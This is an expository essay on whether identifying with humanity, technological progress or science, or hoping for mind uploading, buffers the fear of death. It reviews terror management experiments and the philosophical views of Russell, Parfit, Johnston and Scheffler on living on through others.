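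Pacific Standard's *Accepting a Warming Planet Could Cool Urge To Go To War* describes another experiment, conducted in January 2009 during the Israeli invasion of Gaza, with 100 Muslim students who were Palestinian citizens of Israel. Half the students thought about their own death. All of them rated statements about coexistence, including "we need to find a way to live in peace with the Jews", and then completed an 11-item questionnaire on common humanity, with statements such as "All people are linked to each other in a shared human bond".

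Combining a reminder of death with climate change made students with a strong sense of common humanity more supportive of peace. It made those with a weak sense of it slightly less supportive, although this decrease was only marginally significant. Comparing the two groups is risky because the students answered the questions on common humanity at the end, when the reminder of death might already have changed their answers.

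Later research on climate change has often found the opposite. King and Williamson (2024), in a conference poster titled *The Existential Threat of Climate Change*, report that among 273 college-age people, reminders of death and of climate change both increased disparagement of outsiders. Pacific Standard's *How the Threat of Climate Change Spurs Ethnocentrism* describes a study in a central European country in which climate warnings made people more ethnocentric, and another in which the threat made people conform more to their group. According to *Climate change threats increase modern racism as a function of social dominance orientation*, information about the harm climate change does can make people more hostile to immigrants, especially if they already believe that some groups should dominate others.

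A shared danger might strengthen whatever loyalty a person already has, which could explain these results. The Palestinian students who became more peaceful already believed in a common human bond. The people who became more hostile in the research on racism preferred dominance, which is associated with low identification with humanity. But this explanation was formed after the results were known, and none of these studies set out to test it.

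### Whether a group needs outsiders

The American social psychologist Marilynn Brewer has given the best-known reason to doubt that humanity can serve as a group identity in the way a nation does. In her theory of optimal distinctiveness, published in 1991, people have opposing needs to belong and to be different from others, and they feel most attached to groups that satisfy both. A city orchestra meets both needs for a cellist who plays in it, because she belongs with her colleagues and differs from most people in the city. She also belongs to humanity, but that doesn't distinguish her from anyone she will ever meet.

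Greenberg, Pyszczynski and others reported in 1997 that people reminded of death tried to compensate for threats to their distinctiveness as well as threats to their inclusion in a group. If so, fear of death might push people away from humanity and toward a smaller group, such as an orchestra, rather than always toward the largest and most lasting group they can find.

Humanity may also seem too loosely connected to count as a single group. People tend to identify with groups whose members are similar, live near one another and share a fate, and Castano and colleagues found that people identify less with a group when it is made to seem less like a unit. Each person has almost nothing to do with most of the other eight billion. In the World Values Survey, people felt much less close to the world (2.51) than to their country (3.25), which is consistent with this doubt.

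The lack of outsiders does not seem to be the main reason, because people in the same survey felt hardly closer to their continent (2.59), which has plenty of outsiders, than to the world. Brewer might argue that a continent is also far too inclusive to make anyone feel distinct. Shared institutions, a shared language and daily contact could explain the gap equally well, since most countries have them and most continents do not.

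Animals can also serve as outsiders to humanity. Sharp (2019), in a University of Alberta thesis, describes the terror management view that people value the idea of being human because it separates them from animals, which plainly die. Machines may come to serve as outsiders too. *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* reports a link between people's experience of artificial intelligence and their identification with the species, though something other than the contrast with machines could explain it. People can also identify with more than one group. A woman could feel distinct as a Norwegian and take comfort in the permanence of humanity, in which case humanity would not need outsiders.

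Defenders of humanity as a group also reply that a common danger could unite it. According to Hamer and McFarland, the psychologist Gordon Allport thought that human conflict would be endless unless humanity became a common group. Ronald Reagan once suggested that a power from outer space might unite humanity, and an article published by the Carnegie Endowment applies his remark to climate change. But Reagan's example involves an enemy as well as a danger, so it fits Brewer's view at least as well as it fits the defenders' reply.

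Two established psychological theories disagree about how a threat affects people in different groups. Craig and Richeson (2011) compare them in research on how discrimination affects the way members of one minority think about other minorities. According to the common ingroup identity model, people who come to see themselves as members of one larger group favour everyone in it as they favour their own group. According to the social identity threat view, people under threat defend the smaller group they already belong to. A danger to all humanity could cause either response.

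The pandemic was close to a natural test of whether a common danger draws people toward humanity, and evidently it did not do so in general for long. *Global human identification* describes a study in Spain and Chile in which identification with all humanity fell over two months of strict lockdown, as people became exhausted and turned to more local concerns. This is compatible with the British results of Li and colleagues, who found only that the most anxious people identified more strongly than others a month later, since identification could fall on average while falling less among the frightened.

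A common project might do better, because it needs no enemy and can give people something to finish together. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox. *Global human identification* describes international experiments by Gianluca Grimalda, Nancy Buchan and Brewer, in which a global social identity predicted cooperation at local, national and global levels. It remains uncertain whether the effect also runs the other way, so that working together creates such an identity. Large projects can also serve loyalty to both humanity and a nation. The Apollo 11 astronauts left a plaque on the Moon in the name of "all mankind" and planted an American flag beside it.

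## Progress and technology as the thing that lasts

An engineer who worked on Apollo 11 might have felt she was serving the United States, or all mankind. Or she might have cared most about spaceflight itself, as one step in the growth of knowledge and technology. This growth is a process rather than a group of people, and it has already outlasted many of the states that contributed to it, so it could appeal to someone who wants to live on through something larger.

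### What identifying with a process could mean

People can identify with a group because they belong to it, but nobody belongs to technological progress, so identifying with it has to mean something slightly different. The nearest equivalent is to think of its history as partly one's own and to care whether it continues after one's death. A retired chemist may feel this because she contributed to her science, and a bus driver may feel it too if he has read about astronomy all his life and says that "we" have landed on Mars. Someone who felt this way might not even mind whether it was human beings who continued the progress.

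Believing in progress differs from identifying with it. Someone who is certain that computers will keep improving may be indifferent to the prospect or dread it, and someone who loves science may expect it to decline. Most of the relevant experiments measured only belief, so they are indirect evidence about identification.

Hoping that technology will save one's own life is different again. Suppose two men of sixty follow research on ageing and learn that a cure will come in 2150. The one who wanted literal immortality through a cure will not get what he hoped for, but the one who found symbolic immortality by identifying with medicine can still be pleased, because what he cares about will go on without him. The two hopes can mix, since anyone who has his body frozen needs a civilisation that will last long enough to revive him.

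### An essay calling progress an illusion

The British philosopher John Gray argues that faith in progress has replaced religion as a source of meaning in modern secular societies. He sees the belief that history is leading somewhere better as a humanist version of the Christian belief in salvation. If he is right, terror management theory predicts that faith in progress helps to control the fear of death, as religion is supposed to.

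*Things will get better* (Rutjens, van der Pligt and van Harreveld, 2009) reports three experiments on belief in progress as a defence against the fear of death. The researchers used a short essay, based on Gray's ideas, arguing that history moves in cycles and that human progress is an illusion. In the first experiment, people who had been thinking about their own death disagreed with the essay more than others did. In the second, reading the essay brought death-related words to mind more readily. In the third, the researchers strengthened some participants' belief in progress and also varied whether participants thought about death. Strengthening the belief reduced the effect of the death reminder on death-related thoughts. It also made people less defensive when they read an essay that attacked their cultural worldview.

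The third experiment is the most valuable because, unlike in the Padua and Valencia experiments, the researchers changed people's belief in progress and then looked for signs that the belief protected them. But all three experiments treated progress as one thing. Someone who rejects the essay may be defending the hope that people will become kinder, the hope that medicine will improve, or a cheerful view of the future.

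### Progress as a substitute for control

The same three psychologists soon offered another explanation for belief in progress. People who feel they have little control over their lives may take comfort in thinking that humanity will have things under control later. Religious people can take similar comfort in a God who is in charge now. The researchers published four studies of this idea in 2010, and Rutjens describes them in detail in his doctoral thesis, *Start making sense* (2012).

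In the first study, 36 people recalled a recent event that they either could or could not control, such as a missed train connection, and then rated the writer of the essay against progress on a nine-point scale. Those who recalled a lack of control rated him lower (4.42 against 5.63). In the second study, 155 people gave three reasons why the future is controllable or uncontrollable. Thinking of it as uncontrollable lowered his rating from 5.01 to 4.06 but barely changed the rating of someone who had written a hostile essay about Dutch Railways (4.61 against 4.71), so a lack of control did not just make people dislike critics.

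For the third study, 25 students filled in a questionnaire during a flight and 18 others filled it in on a university campus. The passengers felt less in control and believed more strongly in progress (4.13 against 3.41 on a seven-point scale). Rutjens attributes the stronger belief to the loss of control, but he could not assign students to the plane at random, and people on their way to a holiday may be optimistic for other reasons. A Sobel test of whether feelings of control explained the difference gave 1.63, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

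The fourth study separated technological from moral progress. Participants again recalled an event they could or could not control. Those who recalled a lack of control gave higher priority to funding stem cell research and nanotechnology. Then 43 of them drew lines on empty graphs to show how they expected technology and morality to develop. A line could rise by at most about 18 millimetres.

| Average rise of the line, in millimetres | After recalling a lack of control | After recalling control |
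|---|---|---|
| Technological progress, 2009–2020 | 13.50 | 10.76 |
| Technological progress, 2009–2100 | 17.82 | 14.10 |
| Moral progress, 2009–2020 | 7.55 | 0.67 |
| Moral progress, 2009–2100 | 6.77 | 1.10 |

Every difference in the table was statistically significant except the one for technology up to 2020. People who recalled being in control expected almost no moral progress but a great deal of technological progress, which fits Gray's remark that technological progress is a fact while moral progress has to be taken on faith. Recalling a lack of control raised both expectations, without any mention of death.

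### Moral progress and technological progress after a death reminder

Rutjens and his colleagues, who now included Tom Pyszczynski, then asked which kind of progress protects people from the fear of death. They expected only moral progress to do so, because better tools do not make people better and can help them do worse things. Rutjens borrows the Polish poet Stanisław Lec's image of a cannibal who uses a knife and fork but is still a cannibal. On this argument, people have to believe that "we will improve", not just that things will improve, to give history a meaning.

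The thesis contains an early version of this research, with two experiments. In one, 85 students each read an essay attacking moral progress, technological progress or Dutch Railways, and then completed 11 word fragments that could become death-related words. Those who read the attack on moral progress produced an average of 5.72 such words, compared with 4.68 for technological progress and 4.54 for Dutch Railways. The essay on technology produced few more than the one on railways even though it mentioned that new diseases will always appear, which might be expected to bring death to mind. In a separate test, students had found the two essays on progress about equally convincing. But the difference in death-related words between those two essays just missed significance, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that the two kinds of progress differ.

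The other, larger experiment used a representative sample of 276 Dutch adults. They wrote about death or dental pain and filled in a mood questionnaire. They then used a slider to rate how much moral progress and how much technological progress they expected in the next decade, from −10 (decline) to +10 (progress). The researchers also measured the strength of the participants' religious faith.

Among people with little religious faith, the death reminder raised expected moral progress by about two points. It had no detectable effect on expected moral progress among the strongly religious, or on expected technological progress in either group. A further test confirmed that the reminder affected the two kinds of belief differently, and that this difference depended on religiosity. The test was necessary because one effect can be significant and the other non-significant even when they are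 nearly the same size.

The published article, *A march to a better world?* (2016), reports the same pattern. It traces the lack of an effect among religious people mainly to Protestants, who had the strongest faith, believed most firmly that human beings are sinful and were the least hopeful about humanity's future. *Is belief in moral progress a substitute for religion?* (2015), on the religion website Patheos, quotes the researchers' conclusion that secularisation might not make the world better, but that people looking for meaning at least become more inclined to believe in one.

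When Rutjens split the sample by religiosity, 39 per cent of the less religious half expected moral progress after thinking about death, compared with 27 per cent after thinking about dental pain. Even after thinking about death, more than half of this group expected decline.

### Why this counts against the technological form of the thesis

More than 92 per cent of the Dutch participants expected technology to advance, whatever they had written about and however religious they were. Those reminded of death became more hopeful about morality, even though most of them expected it to get worse. This suggests that they didn't simply want something that would carry on without them, since technology would have been the safest choice. When the researchers asked what participants meant by moral progress, many mentioned altruism, tolerance and people living together peacefully. The death reminder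 therefore affected hopes about how people treat one another, which is closer to an attachment to humanity than to technology.

Someone who still sees technology as a defence against the fear of death could reply that people don't need to defend a belief nobody disputes. But the belief had room to grow stronger, since the average forecasts in Rutjens's chart lay between 3 and 7 on a scale that ended at 10. An undisputed belief can also be attacked, and if belief in technology had been suppressing thoughts of death, the essay against it should have brought them to mind.

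A better reply is that the study may have asked the wrong people. Most Dutch adults probably don't think of technology as part of who they are. Reminders of death seemed to strengthen group ties mainly in people who defined themselves through groups, so they might strengthen belief in technology mainly in engineers, programmers or people who have spent years thinking about the far future. The study could also have missed a modest effect. Among less religious people, expected technological progress rose by about half a point in the study's estimate, and the reported significance level implies a plausible range from a fall of half a point to a rise of one and a half.

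Rutjens compares the studies and notes that a lack of control raised belief in both technological and moral progress, while a reminder of death raised belief only in moral progress. He suggests that technology reassures people about control and morality reassures them about death. This would be a problem for the technological form of the thesis. It would also be a problem for Fritsche's theory, because if reminders of death worked mainly by making people feel powerless, they should have raised belief in technological progress too.

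The two studies are hard to compare directly because the death study asked only about the next ten years. In the control study, the rise in expected technological progress was not significant on the ten-year graph either, but it was on the graph that ran to 2100. Over ten years, then, both threats clearly raised moral optimism, but their effect on technological optimism was uncertain. A death study that asked about the year 2100 would be a fairer test, and a more relevant one, since most participants could expect to live through the next decade.

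All these results come from one group of researchers, and most of the samples were small. The finding about moral progress is statistically stronger than many in this literature, but other death-reminder experiments have failed to replicate, which is a reason to doubt it until another laboratory repeats it. If it proved false, the technological form of the thesis would still have no positive result of its own.

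### Belief in science

The best candidate for such a result is a study of belief in science. In *Scientific faith*, Farias, Newheiser and colleagues (2013) wrote a ten-item questionnaire with statements such as "The scientific method is the only reliable path to knowledge" and "Science is the most valuable part of human culture". They gave it to 100 rowers; 52 were less than an hour from the start of a race and 48 were at a training session. The rowers about to race felt more stress and believed more strongly in science, averaging 4.03 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.54 for those at training.

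In a second experiment, 60 staff and students at British universities, most of them not religious, wrote about either death or dental pain. Those who wrote about death scored 3.94 on belief in science, compared with 3.41 for the others. Writing about death did not significantly change their belief that genes and upbringing determine people's behaviour. Farias and colleagues concluded that some secular people may turn to science for reassurance much as their ancestors turned to the gods.

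With about 30 people in each group, this experiment had roughly a 30% chance of detecting an effect of the average size found in the 2025 literature review. The rowers also fit poorly with a theory about death, since they were worried about a boat race. If ordinary nerves have the same effect as thoughts of dying, people may hold on to their convictions whenever they feel anxious. The difference between the groups of rowers could also have other causes, because the researchers did not randomly assign who was tested before a race.

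Even if both results are sound, they do not show that people want science to outlast them. Farias and colleagues distinguish belief in science, which is confidence in a method of finding things out, from belief in progress. A person can believe in science while being deeply pessimistic about the future. None of the ten statements is about whether science will continue. The researchers also did not test whether affirming a belief in science reduces anxiety. Zarzeczna and Preston (2025) report in *Meaning in Science as a Response to Existential Threat* that Farias and Newheiser later tried this with scientists and found that it did not protect them against stress.

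Zarzeczna and Preston also ran a much larger experiment and registered their plan in advance. They analysed the answers of 697 non-religious people in Britain and the United States who had written about death or dental pain. They tested for a change in what they call spirituality of science, not in belief in science, which they measured before the writing task. Participants rated statements such as "Science makes me feel deeply connected to everything". This is closer to identification than anything in the earlier questionnaire, because it measures a feeling of connection and not just an opinion about knowledge.

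The reminder of death made almost no difference. The average was 4.61 on a seven-point scale after writing about death and 4.52 after writing about dental pain, a gap of 0.07 standard deviations. The plausible range for this gap is −0.07 to 0.22, so even a fairly small increase is unlikely. The data fitted the hypothesis of no difference about seven times better than the alternative.

Only 35 per cent of the people who wrote about death described feeling anxious about it, and 29 per cent said they were not afraid. Zarzeczna and Preston wondered whether the task had failed to frighten people, but the result was much the same when they left out those who said they were unafraid. They also suggest that spirituality may be too private to offer symbolic immortality in the way a shared culture might. That is possible, so the study leaves open whether belief in science would rise, but it is evidence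 against the idea that reminders of death generally make secular people feel more connected to the universe through science.

Survey data give a little more support to the idea that people find meaning in the scientific enterprise. For *Dare to know! The existential costs of a faith in science*, Folk, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) surveyed 501 American adults and then 500 Americans working in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They distinguished scientism, the view that science is the only real source of knowledge, from optimism about what science and technology do for people. More optimistic people found slightly more meaning in life (correlations of .12 and .09), while those who scored higher on scientism found less (−.22 and −.10). Folk and colleagues suggest that optimists may see themselves as part of "a larger whole" that helps humanity reach its potential.

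This suggestion describes identification with a process fairly well, but the survey had no questions about it or about death, and one of its results even suggests the opposite. The researchers separately measured whether people felt that their lives mattered in the universe, the part of meaning closest to symbolic immortality. Before adjusting for religion and other beliefs, optimism about science had no detectable link with this feeling in the general sample (−.03) and a slightly negative one among the technical workers (−.11). After the adjustment, the link was positive in the general sample but close to zero among the technical workers, whom one would most expect to feel that they matter because of what science achieves.

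### Uploading the mind

In 2018 the Finnish psychologist Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues reported that people who were more anxious about death found mind uploading more morally acceptable. This is not necessarily evidence that fear of death draws people to technological civilisation.

The participants read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots, which replace his brain cells one by one and copy his mind to a computer. His body collapses and he wakes up inside the machine. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) used the same story in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a survey of 1,007 people. Participants rated the scientist's actions from 1 to 7 on nine items, such as whether he had acted "in a morally correct way", and answered questions about what happens after death and about the meaning of their own lives.

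People who believed that death is the end approved of the scientist most (4.58 on average), followed by those who were unsure (4.21) and those who believed in some kind of afterlife (3.91). People who felt that their lives mattered in the larger scheme of things approved less (a correlation of −0.19), whatever they believed about an afterlife. Having a clear purpose, or feeling that one's life makes sense, was not separately linked to approval once the researchers controlled for the feeling of mattering.

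Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people who feel they matter may expect to leave something behind and so have less use for a digital afterlife. On this reading, uploading appeals most to people who expect neither heaven nor a legacy. It would be a substitute for symbolic immortality, because someone who expects to go on living has less need to live on through anything else. The researchers also mention experiments from 2020 by Vail, Soenke and colleagues, in which the prospect of greatly extended life made atheists less afraid of death, while the prospect of a surviving soul did not.

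Another possible explanation is that people who feel they matter regard the body as sacred and see uploading as an offence against nature. Religious people might also see it as suicide, though in the 2018 research people who condemned suicide approved of uploading more. The 2023 analysis was exploratory and shows only correlations. The questions about an afterlife came after the story, which might have influenced the answers.

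None of these explanations implies that people who approve of uploading are attached to civilisation. The scientist in the story saves himself, and participants could approve because they would like to be saved too, or because they think people may do as they please with their own bodies. The surveys included no question about whether humanity or its technology should continue. In Laakasuo's research, approval was also associated with Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate other people for one's own ends, which is an unlikely trait in someone devoted to a common project. Someone who wants to be uploaded needs a working computer and a person to maintain it, but might not care what happens to science once those are secure.

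To test whether people use technological civilisation as a defence against the fear of death, researchers would have to separate the civilisation's future from the participants' own. They could tell some participants that discovery will continue for thousands of years and others that it will stop in a century, while promising both groups the same medicine and comforts during their lifetimes. If the second group then had more thoughts of death, the difference could not come from a hope that technology would save them from dying.

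## Whether living on through humanity is a kind of survival

An engineer who takes comfort in the future of technology usually expects to die before it arrives. Psychologists might find that her attachment to that future makes her less afraid of dying, but that would not show whether she has good reason to be less afraid. Some philosophers think she does. Their most modest claim is that people with wide interests lose less when they die. Their boldest is that very good people literally survive in those who come after them.

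### Caring about things that will continue

Bertrand Russell, in *The Fear of Death*, a passage from his essay "How to Grow Old", offered comfort without promising survival. He thought young men who expect to die in battle could fairly feel cheated of the best things in life. But he called the fear of death "somewhat abject and ignoble" in an old man who has known joy and sorrow and done what work he could. To overcome it, he recommended making one's interests gradually wider and more impersonal. He compared a good life to a river that starts out narrow and fast, then broadens, slows and finally merges with the sea.

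The image relies on the argument that death is bad for a person because it takes away what he cares about. If he cares mainly about things outside himself, such as physics or the welfare of younger people, death takes away much less, because those things will continue, and so he has less to fear. Open Culture's *Bertrand Russell’s Advice For How (Not) to Grow Old* (2026) quotes the end of the passage, where Russell hopes to die while still at work, knowing that others will carry on what he can no longer do.

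Physics probably will continue, but the argument helps only someone who fears losing the things he cares about. *Kolodny, Niko* (2014), a blogger's notes on a commentary by the philosopher Niko Kolodny, separates the fear of missing future goods from the fear of being extinguished. Russell's river loses its individual being when it reaches the sea, which is what a person with the second fear dreads. The fear of annihilation that Castano and colleagues described is also of this second kind, so Russell's advice may not relieve the fear most central to terror management theory.

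### Parfit: death breaks only some connections

The British philosopher Derek Parfit tried to change what people think extinction is. Most people assume that any future experience will either be theirs or not, with nothing in between. In an early paper, Parfit suggested that this belief makes them more depressed by the thought of ageing and death.

Parfit himself thought that a person's existence over time consists only of physical and psychological connections, with no separate self underneath and no further fact about whether the later person is really the same one. Parfit (1973) called some of the psychological connections "direct", such as those between an experience and the memory of it, or between an intention and the later act that carries it out. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of a day when she was six, but a chain of overlapping memories can still link her to it.

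In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit applied this view to his own death. Death would end the direct connections between his present experiences and any future ones. Other connections would remain, because people would remember him, have thoughts influenced by his and act on his advice. If there is no further fact about identity, his being dead consists only in the loss of the direct connections. He wrote that once he had seen this, his death seemed less bad to him. *So It Goes* quotes him as saying that he had once felt trapped in a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and now felt that he lived in the open air.

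Parfit accepted that no one living after his death would be him, and he did not say that he would survive. The philosopher Roman Altshuler goes further in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, taking the connections that remain after death as a model of partial survival.

Many philosophers reply that Parfit left out the first-person point of view. When a widow remembers her husband's jokes, he doesn't experience anything, and he still wouldn't if many other people remembered them too. On this objection, the connections that remain after death are the wrong kind to count as survival, however many there are.

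Even if Parfit was right, his argument gives little support to the idea of living on through humanity. The connections he listed depend on influence, not attachment, so a hated dictator leaves more of them than a kind recluse who loved humanity. They also fade with time. A farmer who died in 1200 has almost no traceable influence on anyone's thoughts today, and he would have no more if humanity were certain to last another million years. An engineer whose designs remain in use would have more, but most people could take comfort in only a few generations of such influence.

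### Johnston: the good survive in other people

Mark Johnston argues in *Surviving Death* (2010) that some people literally survive death, without a soul or anything else supernatural. His reasoning, which the philosopher Steven Luper sets out in *Review of Mark Johnston, Surviving Death*, has four steps in outline.

1. No self lasts through a person's life. A perspective on the world opens when someone wakes up and stays open all day, and another opens the next morning. People mistake these for one lasting thing, much as a cinema audience sees a series of still pictures as a gangster running down a street.
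2. Nature therefore does not settle who I will be tomorrow. I will be whoever has the interests I identify with, meaning those that I treat as my own when I decide what to do.
3. An extremely good person gives everyone's interests the same weight as her own, and "everyone" includes people who will live after her death.
4. She therefore identifies with their interests and goes on existing in them. In the publisher's summary, each new baby gives a good person a new face.

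Most of the controversy is about the claim that concern settles identity. Johnston supports it by imagining communities that draw the limits of a person differently, each with its own pattern of concern for the future. No evidence would show any of them to be wrong. He rejects the idea that identity is merely relative to a community, and the idea that it is a hidden fact that no evidence could reveal. He thinks the best remaining explanation is that people's responses help make it true that someone is the same person, as human responses to a surface help make it true that the surface is red.

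The obvious objection is that caring about someone does not make you that person. A mother may care about her daughter's future as much as her own, but she doesn't feel her daughter's toothache. Concern also seems to depend on identity. A man saves for his old age because he believes that the pensioner will be him. If identity depended on concern instead, a severely depressed patient who cared nothing about next year would seem not to survive until then, even though he will still be alive.

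Johnston could answer that this assumes a fact about identity that is independent of what people care about, and he has argued that there is no such fact. But his comparison with colour does not fully support his view. Colour depends on how people in general respond, so one man cannot make grass red by responding to it oddly, whereas on Johnston's view each person's own concern determines whom he will become. The imaginary communities might equally show that the question of who survives sometimes has no definite answer.

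Luper objects that hardly anyone would benefit. People who love their families, serve their communities and help strangers still fall short of complete impartiality, so they die as completely as the wicked do. Johnston says that such people can at least "see through" death, because they value human flourishing and know that it will continue. Luper doubts that this is much comfort, because the people who outlive me will die too, many of them badly or too soon, and caring more about them gives me more to worry about. This objection also applies to Russell. Johnston told Luper that he had not meant to show that being good is in a person's interest, only that death gives good people no reason to be discouraged and that they face it much better than the self-absorbed.

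Few people who identify with humanity would meet Johnston's condition. Someone can score high on McFarland's scale without treating a stranger's interests as equal to her own. Anyone who took up humanity's cause in order to survive would still be putting herself first, and so would fail to meet the condition. A person also could not survive in technology itself, because inventions have no interests for her to share.

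### Scheffler's two cases

In his lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), Samuel Scheffler denies that anyone survives in other people, and he believes that death is the complete end of a person. By "afterlife" he means only that other human beings will go on living, which he argues matters to people far more than they notice.

He asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He thinks few people would be indifferent just because they won't be there to see it. They would grieve for everyone they love, and many would also lose interest in what they were doing. A scientist looking for a cure for cancer would have little reason to continue, because success may be decades away and its value lies in sparing large numbers of people over a long period. Much the same is true of political reform, new buildings and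 having children. People normally pursue such projects cheerfully even if they expect to die before the results arrive.

In this doomsday case, however, friends and children die early, and that alone could explain the horror. Scheffler therefore adds an infertility case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years but everyone alive can still live to old age. In the novel, people become listless, and even books, food and sex lose much of their appeal. Scheffler finds this plausible, but he assumes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. He calls this assumption the "afterlife conjecture".

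Scheffler reaches this conclusion by comparing the infertile world with the real one. Everyone now alive will be dead before very long, yet hardly anyone regards this as an emergency or gives up work because of it. In the infertile world the same people die at the same ages, and the only difference is that nobody replaces them. If that difference would make people's activities seem pointless, then whether the activities seem worthwhile depends more on strangers not yet born than on the survival of the people now engaged in them. Scheffler claims only that people's ability to find things worthwhile depends more on humanity's future than on their own, not that they would generally work harder to save humanity than to save themselves.

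Scheffler considers two simpler explanations. The first is that people in the novel might be in shock because they grew up expecting humanity to continue. He replies that people who had always known they were the last generation would probably never have gained much confidence in the first place. The second is that people might be worried about who will look after them when they are old. He imagines robots that could do so, and does not believe they would restore everyone's spirits.

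Scheffler also thinks people take the value of their activities to depend on whether humanity actually has a future, not just on whether they believe it does. If a drug made the last generation falsely believe that children would be born, their work might seem worthwhile again, but nobody choosing in advance would think this as good as a real future. He allows that people could be wrong about this dependence, and that a historian's research, for example, might be just as valuable if there were no later generations.

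Scheffler doubts that nonhuman successors would do as well. If human beings were about to disappear, their replacement by a new species of intelligent, nonhuman persons might be some consolation, depending on what those persons were like and how their history was connected with ours. But he thinks it matters to people that human beings survive, even though later generations will change in ways that people today would not welcome.

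### The replies

The philosophers Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt objected to Scheffler's suggestion that his cases reveal the limits of human egoism. According to *Death and the Afterlife*, Johnston's Boston Review essay on Scheffler's book, they argued that a person who would find life empty in an infertile world has a selfish reason to hope that such a world never comes about. Scheffler replied that little depends on the word "egoism", since people would still be surprisingly vulnerable to the fate of strangers.

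Frankfurt also doubted that so much would lose its value. A painter or composer can find great satisfaction in making something good even if nobody will be alive to enjoy it two months later, and the same goes for anything people value for its own sake. Altshuler replies that valuing a thing differs from being willing to do the work of producing it. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island that will sink into the sea soon after his death, and doubts that Frankfurt would bother to write a response to Scheffler there. But Frankfurt would have no living readers on the island either, so the example shows more clearly that writers need an audience than that they need future generations.

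Wolf thought that people who knew they were the last generation could still find enough value in their present lives to live them well, for instance by caring for one another. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling*, also argues that value and meaning could survive both of Scheffler's cases. These replies accept that cancer research would lose its point, but they dispute how much else would lose its value. Nobody can settle that by imagination, as Scheffler admits when he calls his predictions conjectures.

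Scheffler asked whether people would rather die sooner and let humanity continue, or live longer as the last human being on earth. He would choose to die sooner, but mainly because he thinks a life alone would be worthless. Kolodny suggested a different choice, in which a person can either die sooner and let humanity continue, or live to old age in company, after which humanity dies with him. Anyone who still gives up the extra years can't be doing so to avoid loneliness.

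In *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler argues that living for ever would also undermine people's values, so they need to die themselves and need others to live on. Kolodny saw a difficulty here: if an endless life would contain nothing worth valuing, it is unclear what people lose by dying. He answered that people's fear of their own extinction cannot be an ordinary self-interested fear of missing something good. He also questioned whether immortals would stop caring about things, since even someone who lives for ever can miss a chance that comes only once.

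Johnston objects in Boston Review that a condition for valuing things need not matter more than the things themselves. Nobody could value anything without the Big Bang, but it would be absurd to say that the Big Bang matters more to a father than his children do. Scheffler had anticipated a version of this objection that used oxygen as the example. He replied that people also care about humanity's future for its own sake, and that they would see its loss as a reason why other things mattered less. This is a fair answer to the charge of absurdity, but it doesn't show that humanity's future matters more to people than their friends do. Johnston points out that people have had all their lives to get used to the idea that their friends are mortal, while few have ever thought of the species as mortal. A fair test would make both losses sudden. He imagines that everyone you love is in a prison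 that a bomb will destroy within the hour. You can save them, but if you do, a device will wipe out humanity after they have died of old age. Many people would surely save their friends. Johnston's own version is more carefully balanced, and he says he does not know what he would choose in it.

### Why the distant end of humanity troubles so few

If people need humanity to have a future, it is odd that they are so calm about its certain end. In the film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The audience laughs, although Alvy is right about the facts. In *Thought experiment 13*, Edmonds (2025) accepts that the sun will run out of fuel in a few billion years, but says this has not stopped him from writing his article.

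Scheffler thinks people require only that humanity last for a healthy and indefinitely long time after their deaths. He gives no real reason for this beyond suggesting that periods such as billions of years are too large for people to fit into their thinking about what matters. His example of cancer research points to a better explanation, which is that most projects need a future of some length but very few need an endless one. A cure that arrives in 2100 would be worth almost nothing if the world ended a month later, but it would lose hardly any of its value if the world ended in five billion years.

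Johnston argues that Scheffler's position leads to a stronger claim, that a generation's lives can be worthwhile only if some later generation's are. A future in which human beings served only as food for aliens would be as depressing as no future at all, so people seem to need later generations whose lives are themselves worthwhile. But humanity will end some day, and the last generation will have no successors, so by this claim its lives will not be worthwhile. The generation before it would then fail the same condition, and so would every earlier one, making every human life worthless. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, in which early investors depend on money from later ones.

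He concludes that the claim is false, because eating with friends, raising children and listening to music are plainly worthwhile now, whatever happens later. Scheffler can avoid the regress if he says only that certain activities need humanity to continue for, say, another thousand years. They would then be pointless only for people living in humanity's last thousand years. But he would have to give up his stronger claim that the very idea of things mattering needs humanity to have a future.

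Humanity's eventual end is a bigger problem for people who hope to escape oblivion through humanity, because five billion years would only postpone oblivion. If they are content anyway, they may never have wanted permanence, or they may not be thinking about the end.

### A part of valuing, or a defence

Scheffler gives a reason to care about humanity's future that does not involve the fear of death. Valuing something normally includes wanting it to last and seeing reasons to protect it. A woman who values medicine will therefore want there to be doctors and patients after she dies, even if she does not fear death. If so, caring about almost anything that takes longer than one life involves concern for humanity's future. That concern would not count as a defence, because fear must help to cause a defence.

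Altshuler defends the opposite view, that people care about future generations because they can't go on themselves and want to leave traces that express who they were. He argues that Scheffler made the wrong comparison. People choose their projects knowing that they will die, so it is no surprise that this knowledge doesn't ruin the projects. The infertile world should instead be compared with a race of immortals who suddenly learned that they were mortal, and their projects might well collapse. The philosopher Michael Slote had objected that no one literally lives on in his books, because books are not parts of the people who write them. Altshuler replies that this would make the wish to live on irrational but would not show that people lack it. His position is close to Lifton's idea of symbolic immortality, although he doesn't claim that the wish for survival is the only reason to care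 about the future.

Scheffler expresses something of this view in his lectures too. He thinks many people want what he calls a personalised relation to the future, and that belonging to a nation or community helps to provide one. They know they won't be there, but they can think they would feel at home if they were. The future then seems more like a party they had to leave early than a gathering of strangers. Scheffler describes this as a way of coping with death and calls it surprisingly comforting. A person could care about humanity's future both for this reason and because her work depends on it.

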